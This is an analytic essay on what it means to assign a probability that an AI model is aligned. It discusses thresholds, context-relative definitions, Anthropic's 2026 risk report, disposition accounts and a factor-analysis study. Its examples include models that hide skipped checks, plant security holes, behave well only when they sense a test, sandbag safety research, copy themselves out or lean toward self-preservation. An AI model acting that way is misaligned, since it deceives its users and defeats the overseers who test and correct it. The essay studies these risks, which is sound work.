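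The philosopher Nicholas Smith proposed in 2010 that a person's degree of belief in any statement is the statement's expected degree of truth, a view Keefe (2016) sets out in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*. If a statement must be completely true or completely false, this gives an ordinary probability. If a person knows all the facts and the statement is a borderline case, it gives the degree of truth. Smith combines uncertainty and degree of truth mainly because people have to choose one action in response to both. Someone facing a dog that may be dangerous, and may be only somewhat dangerous, can't both back away slowly and run off screaming.

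The same expected degree can represent very different beliefs. Person A is certain that M's degree of alignment is 0.8. Person B thinks there is an 80% probability that it is 1 and a 20% probability that it is 0.

| | Belief A | Belief B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected degree | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the degree is at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the degree is at least 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |

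One evaluator may say "M is 80% aligned" to mean that M's degree of alignment is 0.8, while another may mean that there is an 80% probability that its degree is at least 0.9. A customer who needs a degree of at least 0.9 can't tell from the statement alone whether to reject M or accept it with a 20% risk that it falls short.

The difference also affects whether more testing is worthwhile. Suppose using M costs $50,000 and brings in $100,000 multiplied by its degree of alignment. Both people expect a profit of $30,000. Before they decide, someone offers to find out M's exact degree. A already knows it, so the offer is worth nothing to A. B would use M only if the degree turned out to be 1, which gives B an 80% chance of making $50,000 and no chance of a loss. B's expected profit would rise to $40,000, so B should pay up to $10,000 for the information. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational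 Decision* (2025) argues more generally that two rational people can share the same preferences and the same combined degree of belief and still make different decisions, so the two kinds of belief shouldn't be merged.

Keefe also objects that, on Smith's account, two people who both know a man's exact height must believe to the same degree that he is tall, because the facts fix the degree of truth. But one of them may apply the word "tall" more generously. Two people could likewise agree that M fails 0.1% of the time and disagree about how aligned that makes it. Someone has to choose the curve that turns failure rates into degrees, and that choice is at least as hard to justify as a threshold, which is the simplest such curve, jumping from 0 to 1 at a single point.

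Expected degrees can also break the ordinary rules of probability. Many degree theories give "P and Q" the lower of P's degree and Q's degree. For A, "M is aligned and M is not aligned" then gets 0.2, the lower of 0.8 and 0.2, whereas its probability would be 0. An expected degree may be a reasonable summary of someone's opinion, but using it in Bayes' rule as if it were the probability of an event is risky.

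### Where to put the threshold

Ordinary usage of "aligned" probably has no exact threshold, so any particular one can seem arbitrary. If a failure rate of 1% counts as aligned, it seems silly to say that 1.01% doesn't. But a decision often has a natural cut-off.

Suppose M saves the customer $1 on each task, and each failure costs $200. Using M is worthwhile if its failure rate is below 0.5%, since 0.5% of $200 is $1. If each failure costs $10,000 instead, the rate has to be below 0.01%. A model that fails 0.12% of the time is good enough for the first job but not for the second. In the first job, the customer's best choice changes at 0.5%, even though nothing special happens to the model at that rate. The reliability requirement for Sizewell B's primary protection system was a similar cut-off.

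The drawback of this reply is that it leaves no single threshold for "aligned". The number becomes the probability that M is good enough for a particular job, which could be high for one customer and low for another. Someone who doesn't know what the job is could instead give several probabilities, such as 60% for a failure rate below 0.1% and 95% for one below 1%, and let each customer use the relevant one.

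A more serious worry is that averages hide rare disasters, which is how Mythos Preview could be both Anthropic's best-aligned model and its greatest alignment risk. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* quotes the company's explanation that the bad behaviours were rare but "extremely capable and reckless". A scale based on typical behaviour would miss such behaviour almost completely. Chang and colleagues say that EigenBench measures average-case alignment, and that looking for rare catastrophic failures is a separate line of research.

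In principle, weighting failures by their cost solves the problem. If M has a one in a million chance per task of causing a $10 million disaster, this adds $10 to the expected cost of each task, which is ten times what M saves. But there is about a 99% chance that the disaster never happens in 10,000 tasks, so the average cost people observe would probably leave it out and M's record would look fine. Better arithmetic can't correct that omission, and Anthropic says reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

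The customer can at least set a separate limit for the rare disaster, so that it isn't just averaged in with ordinary failures. With the costs above, M would pay for itself if its ordinary failure rate were below 0.25% and its chance of disaster were below one in 20 million per task, since each limit allows at most 50 cents of expected loss. "M is aligned" could then mean that M meets both limits. Someone might be 95% sure that M meets the first limit and have very little idea whether it meets the second, in which case they shouldn't say that M is 95% likely to be aligned.

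## Alignment as a relation to a situation and to particular people

A customer who loses $200 each time M fails can tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a customer who loses $10,000 each time. This is awkward for the graded reading, because it leaves "aligned" without a single threshold. On the context-relative reading, it is normal for M to be aligned for one job and not for the other, and there is no further fact about whether M is aligned.

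"Nearby" works in the same way. Nobody can check the claim that a pharmacy is nearby without knowing which place the speaker has in mind. The pharmacy might be 200 metres from the station and nine kilometres from the airport. Beyond distances like these, there is no further fact about whether the pharmacy is nearby in itself.

Suppose a lawyer asks M for a full summary of a client's file, and M writes an excellent one. If the opposing lawyer gets into the system and asks for the same thing, giving the same summary is a serious breach of confidence, and you can't tell which case occurred by reading the summary.

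Scheming is the hardest case for this view, because a hidden goal looks like a fact about M alone. Defenders can accept that the goal belongs to M but argue that it makes M misaligned only with certain people. If M behaves well in the customer's office while secretly working for a rival company, it is scheming against the customer but aligned with the rival. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, noting that an AI system might be aligned with an adversary of its developers or owners.

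### Misalignment in a single computation

Anthropic has adopted a definition that depends on the situation. Section 2.5 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, treats misalignment as a property of one specific computation that a model performs in a given context. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the wording. A computation is misaligned if it meets both of these conditions:

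- A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find the computation unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act).
- The computation influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

The property is "latent", so the output need not reveal it. Fully understanding the situation might require tools that don't exist yet for examining a model's internal workings. The definition also covers scheming within a single forward pass, the calculation a language model runs to produce one token.

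Here is how the definition applies to four things that might happen inside M:

| Inside M | What the customer sees | Misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| M misreads a 7 as a 1 | A wrong total | No, because this is an honest mistake |
| M registers that it skipped a check and words its report to hide this | A false claim that M checked the totals | Yes |
| M considers planting a security hole, decides that this customer would notice, and writes clean code | Clean code | Yes, because scheming shaped the output |
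| M forms a plan to deceive that could not affect anything it writes | An accurate report | No, because it fails the second condition |

The definition includes the clean code and leaves out the wrong total, while a count of bad outputs would do the opposite. So M could pass all 1,000 tests and still have performed misaligned computations during them.

Mowshowitz likes the definition but would change its first condition in two ways. He would replace "constitution" with something that other companies' models could also violate, and he would count a computation as misaligned only if the reasonable person would, on reflection, find it unacceptable and unjustified. The second change matters when every available option breaks a rule. If M has to either mislead an investor or disobey its customer, and its constitution forbids both, the original wording could make M misaligned whatever it did. The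 probability of misalignment in that situation would be 100% for every model, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

The definition also leaves out some dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz relays AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that a model can carelessly create a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. For example, M might give sloppy instructions to ten other AI agents, one of which then deletes the customer's files to finish its job faster. M's own computation could contain a mistake but no misalignment. A 95% probability that M is free of misalignment doesn't cover this case, though a customer who hears that number might reasonably think it does.

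A model with false information about its situation is a harder case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In such a test, it is acceptable to break into a simulated target but not a stranger's server.

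A person who fully understood the situation would know that the servers were real and what the testers had told Claude. If Claude's processing treated the servers as simulated, that person would probably call the break-in a mistake and blame the people who set up the test. If Claude had registered that the servers were real and carried on anyway, the same commands would have come from a misaligned computation. The definition covers both cases only if "context" includes what the model took its situation to be, which may be hard to establish from a transcript.

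### From computations to a claim about the model

Anthropic also sorts misalignment into types. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, a model is coherently misaligned if it is aligned to a goal or set of preferences that we disfavour, such as helping a rival company. Any other misalignment is incoherent. For instance, a model might hide skipped checks in one task and flatter a user in the next, with no common aim. No current model is likely to be perfectly coherent, and neither are people, so Mowshowitz assumes a loose standard, like the one we would apply to a fairly consistent person acting strategically.

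Pervasive misalignment appears over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss them.

Unlike the basic definition, these terms describe patterns across many computations. Which term applies also depends partly on what the testers check. Suppose M lies about handwritten invoices, and its developer tests only printed ones. The lying is context-dependent because the tests could easily miss it. If the developer adds thousands of handwritten invoices, the tests will probably catch the lying, and it starts to look pervasive although M hasn't changed.

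The basic definition doesn't make M as a whole aligned or misaligned. Anyone who wants to describe M has to generalise over its computations, and there are several ways to do that. Suppose M performs one computation per task, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being misaligned. Here are three claims about the 10,000 real tasks:

- None of the computations will be misaligned. This has a probability of about 90%.
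- No more than 1% of them will be misaligned. This is almost certain.
- If each misaligned computation does $2,000 of damage, the expected damage is $200.

The first is a yes-or-no claim, the second sets a threshold on a rate, and the third adds up harm. The context-relative reading is therefore compatible with the binary and graded readings, and mainly changes what they describe. The numbers also depend on what counts as one computation, just as a failure rate depends on whether we count single emails or whole runs.

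Anthropic's overall conclusion is of the third type. As the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains, the company considers the total catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned computations, then splits it by whether the misalignment is known and how widespread it is. Mowshowitz accepts that such a total exists in the abstract but doesn't know how anyone would calculate it.

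### Dispositions as proportions of cases

People often want to know what M would do in situations that may never arise, and they can't learn that from a claim about the computations it actually performs. A disposition, in philosophy, is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is the usual example. A wine glass is fragile even if it always stays in a cupboard.

A thing isn't necessarily fragile just because it would break if someone dropped it, though that is the obvious account of fragility. In 2008, the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman described a sturdy concrete block with one weak spot. It shatters only if it lands on a particular corner at a particular angle. The block isn't fragile, even when someone is about to drop it in exactly that way and it would break if dropped.

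Manley and Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The cases here are drops from various heights, at various angles and onto various surfaces. A wine glass breaks in a large share of them and the block breaks in hardly any.

Honesty about invoices could work the same way. Suppose M reports honestly on every printed invoice and on 40% of handwritten ones. If 1% of the relevant cases are handwritten, M is honest in 99.4% of cases. If half are handwritten, it is honest in 70%. Someone who requires 99% would call M honest over the first set of cases but not the second. Someone who requires 99.9% wouldn't call it honest over either. So people have to choose both the cases and the proportion before M can have or lack the disposition. (How to choose the cases is a problem in its own right.)

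A disposition stays with M when it moves to an office with different invoices, unlike Carlsmith's "practical alignment", which can be gained or lost in such a move. M still tends to lie about handwritten invoices in an office that never sends it any, just as the wine glass is still fragile in the cupboard. M also remains aligned "with respect to printed invoices" in an office that has none.

But a proportion can hide the cases that matter most. The concrete block is safe against accidents, but someone who knows about its weak corner can aim for it. An attacker who discovers the one invoice in a million that M mishandles can send that invoice every time. A customer with enemies should either require good behaviour in all cases or count only the cases an attacker would choose.

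### When the context is not being tested

Mowshowitz doubts that "context-dependent" misalignment, which can sound minor, is much less dangerous than the pervasive type, and suggests it might be more dangerous. Mowshowitz's reason is that the context could be that the model is confident it is not in training or being tested, or that it has enough power to gain a lot by misbehaving.

Suppose M behaves perfectly whenever it sees signs of a test and dishonestly otherwise. It fails none of its 1,000 test tasks, but it could behave dishonestly in all 10,000 real tasks if none of them looks like a test. Anthropic's distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment combines how widely misalignment appears with how easily testers would find it. M's misalignment is pervasive in that it appears over a very broad range of inputs, but context-dependent in that testing would miss it.

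Anthropic has acknowledged that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The limitations listed in Anthropic's risk report also include the possibility that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

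Signs of a test can change a model's behaviour, sometimes for the worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes "Hacker Opus", a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed tasks. The model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

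I think this objection is a strong one against taking comfort from the word "context-dependent", but it doesn't refute the context-relative reading.

"M is aligned whenever it sees signs of a test" is a definite claim, and in this example it is true, but it is useless to the customer, who needs a claim about the real tasks. Under this reading, the speaker must at least state which of the two claims the 95% applies to.

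The context can be difficult to state, though. If it is "handwritten invoices", the customer can sort the invoices by eye, but nobody can sort tasks in advance by whether M will treat them as tests, because nobody knows which details M responds to.

### Aligned with whom

Common definitions of misalignment often don't specify which people a system should be aligned with. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives a typical definition, under which a system is misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. This leaves open whose intentions count when developers and users disagree.

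*Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, asks whose objectives AI is meant to serve and points out that the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers and of people in the developing world.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices. LaCroix borrows the idea of a principal, a person who hands a task to an agent, from economics. An AI system might perform almost perfectly and hide nothing but still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals to the detriment of another. On this view, institutions have to decide whose interests should count, because improving the model can't settle that question.

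Kierans and colleagues turn this dependence on people into a formula, which they adapted from a model of public controversy. They start with a group of agents, who can be humans or AI systems, and a "problem area", meaning a subject on which the agents have goals. For each pair of agents i and j, c(i, j) is the probability that their goals are incompatible, from 0 for fully compatible goals to 1 for goals that exclude each other. Misalignment is the probability that two different agents, picked at random, have incompatible goals:

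misalignment = the average of c(i, j) over all pairs of different agents

A group might consist of M, its developer, its customer and an investor who will read M's summary. The problem area is whether the summary should include an embarrassing figure. The customer wants to leave it out, and the other three want it in. Of the six possible pairs, the three that include the customer disagree, so misalignment is 3/6, or 0.5.

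Kierans and colleagues also let each agent weight a problem area from 0 to 1 by how much it matters to that agent. They then multiply each pair's conflict by the square root of the product of the two agents' weights. In the table, every weight is 1 except in the last row.

| Group | Calculation | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 3 of 6 pairs conflict | 0.50 |
| The same four, but M sides with the customer | 4 of 6 pairs conflict | 0.67 |
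| The original group without the customer | 0 of 3 pairs conflict | 0 |
| The original four, but the customer's weight is 0.25 | 3 of 6 pairs conflict, each counting as √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5 | 0.25 |

M behaves the same way in three of the four rows, but the score ranges from 0 to 0.5 depending on who is in the group and how much they care.

Misalignment depends on the problem area as much as on the group. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a shop's recommendation system that tries to maximise what each customer spends. For groceries, this mostly suits a customer who wants convenience at a low price, and the misalignment between customer, shop and system is 0.09. For household goods, where the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, it is 0.42. The average, 0.26, doesn't describe either kind of shopping well. The conflict values and weights behind these scores are illustrative, not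 measurements of a real shop.

Unlike most alignment probabilities, the unweighted score is the probability of a clearly defined event, that two agents drawn at random have incompatible goals. But it isn't a credence about M, because someone who knew everyone's goals would still give the original group a score of 0.5. It also measures conflict across the whole group, including between humans. Without M, the developer, customer and investor would score 0.67. To learn about M in particular, we can keep M as one of the two agents and draw only the other at random. M conflicts with one of the other three, so the probability that the two have incompatible goals is 1/3.

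When a large group splits evenly into two completely opposed camps, the score is only about 0.5, because half of all random pairs come from the same camp. With four equal camps, it is about 0.75. A score of 0.5 can therefore describe a group that is as divided as two camps can be, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the group is half aligned.

Kierans and colleagues use c for both the probability and the degree of conflict. A value of 0.5 could mean that two goals have an even chance of being incompatible, or that they are certain to conflict to a moderate extent. These two cases call for different responses, just as an 80% chance of full alignment differs from the certainty of being 80% aligned. Once the formula includes weights, the result is better thought of as a score than as the probability of an event.

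Treating every agent as equally likely to be picked is also a choice. Kierans and colleagues recommend keeping it for fairness, and acknowledge that their model ignores differences in power. In the example, the developer can retrain M, while the investor might not know that M wrote the summary. LaCroix gives the more serious case of predictive policing, where the communities that a system affects most are least able to correct it.

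### Does relativity excuse every model?

If alignment depends on the people and the situation, a developer can always find some sense in which its model is aligned. A model that steals customers' passwords is aligned with the thief who built it, and a model that misbehaves in some situations is still aligned in the others.

The claim that the model is aligned with the thief is true, but it doesn't excuse the model's behavior, and it is a strong reason not to buy the model. A relation can hold without being the one that matters to the listener. For example, a pharmacy may be near the station when the patient is at the airport.

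A more realistic danger is that a developer chooses the situations after seeing the results. If it tests M on 20 kinds of task and finds failures in three, it could accurately announce that M behaved well in all 17 kinds it reports on. Customers can protect themselves by asking the developer to name the situations before testing and to list everything it left out. The other readings allow similar freedom, since a developer could pick a convenient definition of "aligned" or a convenient threshold. The advantage of the context-relative reading is that the claim has to include the choice.

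A claim can be relative and still be a matter of fact. A passenger who walks forward through a train might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track, and anyone with the right instruments can measure both speeds. Similarly, if the developer's written rules are clear enough to apply, the claim "M will break the developer's written rules in no more than 1% of this customer's 10,000 tasks" will turn out true or false, so a person can be 95% confident of it.

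Some terms are harder to specify. For example, reasonable people will disagree about some of M's computations, so whether "a reasonable person would object" may have no definite answer in those cases. A speaker could replace this term with one that can be checked, such as "most members of a named panel would object", but the panel might get some cases wrong.

On this reading, a claim can also cover many situations and groups at once. Suppose M does four kinds of work and has three groups to satisfy in each, which makes twelve separate claims. If someone is 95% confident of each claim, their confidence that all twelve are true could be as high as 95%, if the claims are either all true or all false. It is about 54% if the claims are independent, and only 40% if no two of them can be false at once.

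## The view that alignment is not an event, and that risk of harm should replace it

On the no-event view, people should drop the word "aligned" and give probabilities to particular harms instead. The claim "M will break the developer's written rules in no more than 1% of this customer's 10,000 tasks" is already complete, and adding "so M is aligned" gives the customer no more information.

Car insurers already do something like this. They estimate how likely a driver is to have an accident and how much the accident would cost. They don't have to decide whether the person is a good driver, which people may never agree on.

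### A word that each group fills in

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that different groups fill with their own. For example, almost everyone at an election might favour "change" while wanting different things. Laclau thought such words helped to maintain power, because a group that supplies the meaning can present its own aims as everybody's.

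Kirk and colleagues list many things that researchers have meant by alignment. Some want AI to match people's goals, and others want it to match people's intentions, standards or norms of communication. Those who refer to preferences may mean the ones people reveal by their choices, the ones they state, or the ones they would have under ideal conditions. A model that helps a gambler place another bet probably satisfies the gambler's stated preferences but not the idealised ones.

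The word can't stay this vague once developers start collecting training data. They often ask people to compare or rate a model's answers, and Kirk and colleagues identify two decisions behind every such dataset. Developers choose which qualities to ask about, from something as broad as "which answer is better?" to something as specific as honesty. They also choose whether to define those qualities or let the raters interpret them.

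Researchers have made these decisions very differently. In one study, raters judged how far a text was "aligned with the human value" of morality, with no definition of either term. In another, on summarising books, the raters' instructions were so detailed that they recommended the present tense. Detailed instructions don't remove all disagreement. Chatbot developers at the Chinese company Baidu precisely defined qualities such as coherence and safety, but their raters still agreed fairly little.

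If two developers train models on such different data and each gives a 95% probability that its own model is aligned, the two numbers are probably about different events. Either number could still be about an event. Kirk and colleagues want developers to say which qualities they chose, how they defined them and whose interpretation counted, and a developer that did so could give "aligned" a definite meaning. Their argument counts against using the word without a definition. To reject the word altogether, the sceptic has to add that defining it is not worthwhile, which is plausible when a reader will see only the headline number and assume a different meaning.

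### Values as predictions of behaviour

Sceptics also distrust the word "alignment" because it seems to refer to something behind a model's behaviour. People often worry that an AI is only imitating human values and doesn't "truly care" about them. This resembles the long dispute over whether language models "truly understand", in which nobody can name a test that would satisfy both sides.

A behaviourist about AI values would talk only about what training rewards, how the system has learned to evaluate outcomes, and what it does as a result, not about what it truly cares about. Wherever possible, they would replace questions about values with predictions.

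When asked whether M really cares about honesty, the behaviourist asks where a model that cares about honesty would act differently from one that has only learned to imitate honest models. For example, M might have skipped a check when the customer could never find out and admitting it would get M a worse rating. If the caring model would admit it and the imitator wouldn't, we can ask which M would do. If the two models would act the same in every situation, the customer doesn't need to know which one M is.

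Deception is the hard case for the behaviourist, because a deceptive M would act like an honest one whenever anyone was watching. The behaviourist therefore has to look inside the model. If M secretly prefers some outcomes to others, some part of its network must rank them, and researchers can look for that part.

The difficulty of telling a schemer from a sincere model is more about evidence than about meaning. A schemer does behave differently, although the difference may appear only when it has a real opportunity. "M would plant a security hole if it were sure of getting away with it" is still a prediction, but testers would struggle to stage that situation convincingly. A sceptic who accepts that this prediction is meaningful also accepts that there can be a hidden fact about M, and someone could give that fact a probability. Behaviourism therefore rules out some questions about M's values,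 but not the question of whether M is scheming.

### Anthropic's breakdown of risk

People who doubt that alignment is an event can estimate the risk of harm instead of a probability of alignment. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report takes this approach, although it keeps the word "misalignment". Its estimate of the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations accounts for whatever people do to prevent or limit that harm.

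This total excludes honest mistakes, as Mowshowitz points out, and also smaller harms, even when misalignment causes them. Anthropic concentrates on eight routes to catastrophe, including a model deliberately underperforming on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models, copying itself outside the company, and undermining decisions in major governments. Separate claims cover other routes and misalignment that someone engineers on purpose.

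For the eight routes, Anthropic divides the risk among three sources:

- known misalignment, which people have reason to think probably exists
- unknown severe pervasive misalignment
- unknown severe context-dependent misalignment

"Severe" means that the misalignment could contribute to one of the eight routes. Unknown misalignment that isn't severe therefore adds nothing to the total, by definition. Anthropic then breaks each source into three factors:

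expected unmitigated harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

Anthropic mostly fills in these factors with words.

| Source of risk | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | It occurs, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
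| Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The same arithmetic works for a single customer. Suppose there is a 2% probability that M has some unknown, pervasive misalignment that could lead it to plant security holes. If it does, the expected harm is $5 million, and the customer's precautions would leave 40% of that harm unmitigated. These numbers are invented. The expected loss is

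0.02 × $5,000,000 × 0.4 = $40,000

A customer can compare the expected loss with what M saves, or with the price of better precautions, without having to decide whether M is aligned overall. If spending $15,000 would reduce the unmitigated fraction from 40% to 20%, the expected loss would fall by $20,000, so the precaution would be worth buying.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition, and doubts that anyone can calculate the total. He also disputes one of the estimates, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, people have missed something that should have been easy to notice, so they have probably failed to mitigate it too. He grants that "somewhat likely" is a modest claim.

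The invented example shows why this matters. The factors can depend on a further fact, such as whether M is good at evading the checks people use to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" of this kind, and it acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if that one were false. Suppose the customer is 90% confident that M can't evade the checks, and uses these estimates:

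| | M can't evade the checks | M can evade the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the misalignment | 2% | 10% |
| Expected harm if it occurs | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fraction left unmitigated | 40% | 90% |
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $450,000 |

The overall expected loss is 0.9 × $40,000 + 0.1 × $450,000 = $81,000. More than half of it comes from the possibility the customer considers only 10% likely.

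The customer might instead average the unmitigated fractions first, which gives 45%. This is too low because the formula requires the fraction in cases where the misalignment exists, and M is more likely to be good at evasion in those cases. The correct figure is about 58%. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he objects that the estimate of mitigation has to assume that things have already gone wrong.

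### Low risk from a badly aligned model

The risk of harm from a model can be judged low for reasons other than its alignment. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

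They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions.

A badly aligned model can therefore be low risk, just as a terrible driver who only drives around an empty car park is unlikely to cost the insurer much. Suppose a weak model is 90% likely to have a harmful goal but could do only $1,000 of damage, half of which the customer would prevent. The expected loss is $450. A much stronger model might be only 1% likely to have such a goal but able to do $10 million of damage. If the customer again prevented half, the expected loss would be $50,000, more than a hundred times as much. It would be wrong to infer from the weak model's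 lower risk that it is better aligned, since it is far more likely to have a harmful goal.

Better behaviour can raise the risk of harm by encouraging people to trust a model with more. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz expects a more capable model like Mythos Preview to get more responsibility, more important work and less active supervision. That helps explain how Mythos Preview could be both Anthropic's best-aligned model and its riskiest.

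A claim about risk can also go out of date while the model stays the same. If the customer gives M access to the company's bank account, the expected loss may rise even though M's weights and goals haven't changed. Risk assessments therefore need a date and a description of how people are using the model. Anthropic's report covers its models as of July 15, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers four weeks.

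A risk estimate also needs a named harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Someone told only that "the risk is low" would not learn about the threshold.

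This separation is an advantage for a customer deciding whether to use M this month. It is less reassuring for a developer planning a more capable model, who needs to know how well their alignment training works.

### The question returns in a narrower form

The formula's first factor is the probability that a model has unknown severe pervasive misalignment, which is itself an alignment probability. It concerns a fact about the model that could stay hidden, and people still have to decide how broad "pervasive" is. The sceptic has therefore reintroduced the binary reading and its problem with borderline cases.

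It is also among the hardest factors to estimate. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. Redwood Research argues that the available evidence doesn't strongly support such claims. That evidence includes tests of what models can do and auditing exercises like those METR found unconvincing in 2025. Dividing the risk into factors makes the weakness of this evidence easier to see but doesn't strengthen it.

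A stricter sceptic could remove misalignment from the formula and estimate the probability that M's code will contain a serious security hole, whatever the cause. The customer loses the same amount whether the hole came from a mistake, a hidden goal or an outsider's trick. This works well for common problems, because software companies have long records of security holes. Car insurers can likewise ignore drivers' motives because they have records of millions of accidents.

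There is no record of AI models causing catastrophes by the routes on Anthropic's list, so people estimating how likely one is have to reason about what might cause it. A model's goals are an obvious candidate. The cause also affects which precautions will work. For example, a second reviewer might catch most accidental security holes, but a scheming M could wait until the reviewer was away.

The sceptic can accept all this and reply that the narrower question is still better. Whether M is aligned depends on flattery, rude emails, skipped invoices and attempts to seize power. It is much narrower to ask whether M has an undetected tendency, across many kinds of task, that could lead it to plant security holes. The developer and the customer may never agree about whether M should leave an embarrassing figure out of a summary, but neither wants security holes. Naming the harm settles much of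 the argument over whose values count and helps investigators know what to look for.

Replacing alignment with risk of harm works for harms that people can describe precisely. But "harm" by itself is no clearer than "alignment", so changing "95% likely to be aligned" to "5% likely to be harmful" doesn't specify the event any better. Kirk and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who declined to define "harmful" when they asked people to provoke harmful answers from a model, because the concept was too complex and subjective.

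Claims about risk can be vague too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views. That would help with the vagueness, but just replacing the word "alignment" with "risk" would not.

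Naming harms also has a drawback, because the total omits any harm that nobody thought to name. Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, and Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that if a company lists eight dangers and prepares for each, its success against those eight is weak evidence of how it would handle a surprise. He compares the listed dangers to test questions that a student has already seen. His example of a gap is an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks most of the damage was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, whereas Anthropic's analysis concentrates on intentional harm.

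The sceptic could add a line to the calculation for "everything else". Since nobody can study a harm that hasn't been named, the sceptic would have to estimate its probability from something more general, such as whether M tends to respect people's wishes in situations its developers never anticipated. That tendency is close to what many people wanted "aligned" to mean, and M can have it only if M behaves consistently enough from one situation to the next.

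## Whether a model behaves consistently enough across situations to have one alignment

Someone who has watched M report honestly on invoices will want to know whether it would also be honest about a bug in a customer's software. A single alignment probability for the whole model is useful if honesty in one job makes honesty in the other much more likely. If the two are largely unrelated, a probability based on M's work with invoices applies only to that work.

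The graded reading depends most on consistency, because an average poorly predicts behaviour on any particular job when behaviour varies widely between jobs. The binary reading allows for a good deal of inconsistency, since one hidden goal could make a model act well in some situations and badly in others. The context-relative reading hardly depends on consistency.

### A common factor among 24 models

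The best evidence that a model has one alignment comes from Petrova and Burden, who tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. Average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 2.92 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.66 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Petrova and Burden then looked at whether the same models did well on every kind of behaviour.

They used a form of factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could account for most of the variation in a large table of scores. For example, pupils who do well in maths also tend to do well in history and biology, so one "general ability" score per pupil predicts much of a table of school marks. If marks in different subjects were unrelated, no single score could predict much of the table.

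Models that scored higher on one behaviour tended to score higher on others, as students do with school marks. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviours, 95.3% were positive, and the average was 0.54, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. With the 37 behaviours rescaled to count equally, a single score per model accounted for 60.2% of the total variation. The next-best score added only 7.8%, which is within what random data could produce.

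Self-preservation was the only behaviour that moved against the general score, with a value of −0.113 on a scale from −1 to 1. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But a high score on their benchmark means good behaviour, so the negative value would mean that better-aligned models are more inclined to preserve themselves. The value is so close to zero that I wouldn't read much into its direction, but it does suggest that a model's general score is little help in predicting how the model will react to being shut down.

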